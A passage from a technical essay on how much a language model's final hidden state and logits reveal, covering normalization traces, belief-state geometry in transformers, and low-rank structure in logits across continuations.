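An observer who knew the length of u exactly could therefore work out the length of x. If d = 4,096, ε = 10⁻⁵ and x has length 100, u is shorter than √d by about two parts in a million. If x had length 200, u would be shorter than √d by about half a part in a million.

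To tell these two lengths apart, the observer would need to know the gains and have h at close to 32-bit precision. Rounding the state to bfloat16 typically changes its length by a few tens of parts per million, which would hide the trace even before W is applied. The trace is easy to see only when x is very short. If x had length 1, for example, u would be 2% shorter than √d.

LayerNorm leaves a similar trace of the length but no trace of the average, because it subtracts the average before adding ε. The observer loses little, since in a model that applies LayerNorm before every layer, the average has no effect on any layer's output.

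An outsider can use the missing average to tell LayerNorm from RMSNorm, with a test from *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. After the outsider subtracts a common vector from every logit vector, the last of the d singular values drops sharply only if the model uses LayerNorm.

Subtracting the logits of one prompt was enough for models running at 32-bit precision. At lower precision, the test worked only when the researchers subtracted the average logits over all the prompts, and computing that average in low precision also helped. To check whether biases elsewhere could produce a false result, they ran the test on Gopher-7B, which combines RMSNorm with biases, and correctly found no drop.

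### Earlier layers and other positions

Even with the exact length, the observer would know only the last layer's output at one position. That output is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added to it. If a model has 32 layers, and each adds one vector from its attention part and one from its feed-forward part, the output is a sum of 65 vectors. The observer can't work out the individual vectors from the sum alone.

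The other positions have their own states. For a 1,000-token prompt, a 32-layer model of width 4,096 computes about 131 million numbers in its layer outputs alone, while h contains only 4,096.

Someone with the weights and the prompt can get all of these by running the model, without the logits. If she has the weights but not the prompt, the uniqueness theorem implies that an exact h would determine the prompt, and so every other state. She would still have to find the prompt, which is the hard part.

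That method fails when a researcher has altered a state inside the network, as in Bell's experiments. The prompt alone no longer determines the states above the alteration, and two different alterations could lead to the same h. Full logits could show whether a change in a middle layer reached h, but not how large the change was in that layer.

### The same next token with different futures

A model may need to distinguish two situations that call for the same prediction now. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) examines where small transformers keep such distinctions.

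One of their examples is a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. Someone who joins partway through doesn't know where she is in the pattern. Her belief state is the set of probabilities she gives to the three possible positions, which she updates after every token.

If she has seen "01", only one place in the pattern fits, and the next token must be the random bit. If she has seen "10", the next token is equally likely to be the pattern's 0 or its 1. In both cases, the next token has a 50% chance of being 0.

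| Tokens seen | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% |

A perfect predictor gives the same next-token probabilities in both situations, but it must still store which situation it is in to predict the token after that correctly.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on other processes of this kind and used linear regression to look for the belief states in the networks' internal states. For Mess3, a process with three tokens, the last layer represented the beliefs accurately, both before and after the final normalization. In Mess3, belief states that are far apart also have clearly different next-token predictions.

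The result was different for a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token prediction. The regression did not recover these beliefs from the last layer or any other single layer, but it did from all the layers together. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely followed distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and were much less related to differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

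So information about the future can be spread over the layers and largely missing from the last one. This fits how transformers work, because later positions use a position's earlier layers but not its final hidden state h. But the regression looked only for linear patterns, and Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built network that solves the same task without representing the beliefs linearly, so the last layer may hold more than the regression found.

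These models also had vocabularies of only two or three tokens, so their logits could not have determined h anyway. In a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, if the log-probabilities determine h, two situations with exactly equal predictions must have the same h. Any difference between them inside the model must be in earlier layers or at other positions.

Exactly equal predictions are probably rare in ordinary text. After "once upon a", a model will almost certainly predict "time" whether the prompt asked for a nursery tale or a horror story, but the other 99,999 log-probabilities may well differ slightly between the two. The synonym experiment by Morris and colleagues suggests that such differences are common, although they need not reflect everything the model will use later.

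### Logits after many continuations

An observer who can add text to the prompt can reveal these hidden distinctions. In the repeating pattern, adding a 0 separates the two situations, because the next token must be 0 after "010" and 1 after "100".

Golowich, Liu and Shetty apply this idea to language models in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They build a large table with a row for each opening text and a block of columns for each continuation. The entries are the centred next-token logits after the opening followed by the continuation. A table of much lower rank approximates this one well. The softmax bottleneck doesn't explain that, because it limits the logits after each continuation but doesn't relate one continuation to another.

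They used the pattern to continue a text without showing that text to the model during generation. For each of 50 target openings, they found a weighted combination of other openings' rows that came close to the target's row. They then ran the model on those other openings, combined its logits with the same weights, and sampled 15 tokens one at a time. The resulting predictions were closer to the model's real ones than those of several simpler methods, including one that used an earlier version of the same model.

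One of the simpler methods chose the weights using only the logits for the next token. It predicted the first token well and later tokens much worse. We would expect this if a single logit vector lacks some of the information that shapes the rest of the text. But one vector also gives fewer equations for choosing the weights than many do, so missing information may not explain the whole gap.

Logits computed after many continuations of the text show more about how the model will behave than the final hidden state h does. They require a separate prediction for each continuation, and someone who has only a saved logit vector can't obtain them. Each new logit vector comes from the last layer at a new position, so it can reveal the final hidden state there but not the activations of earlier layers at the original position.
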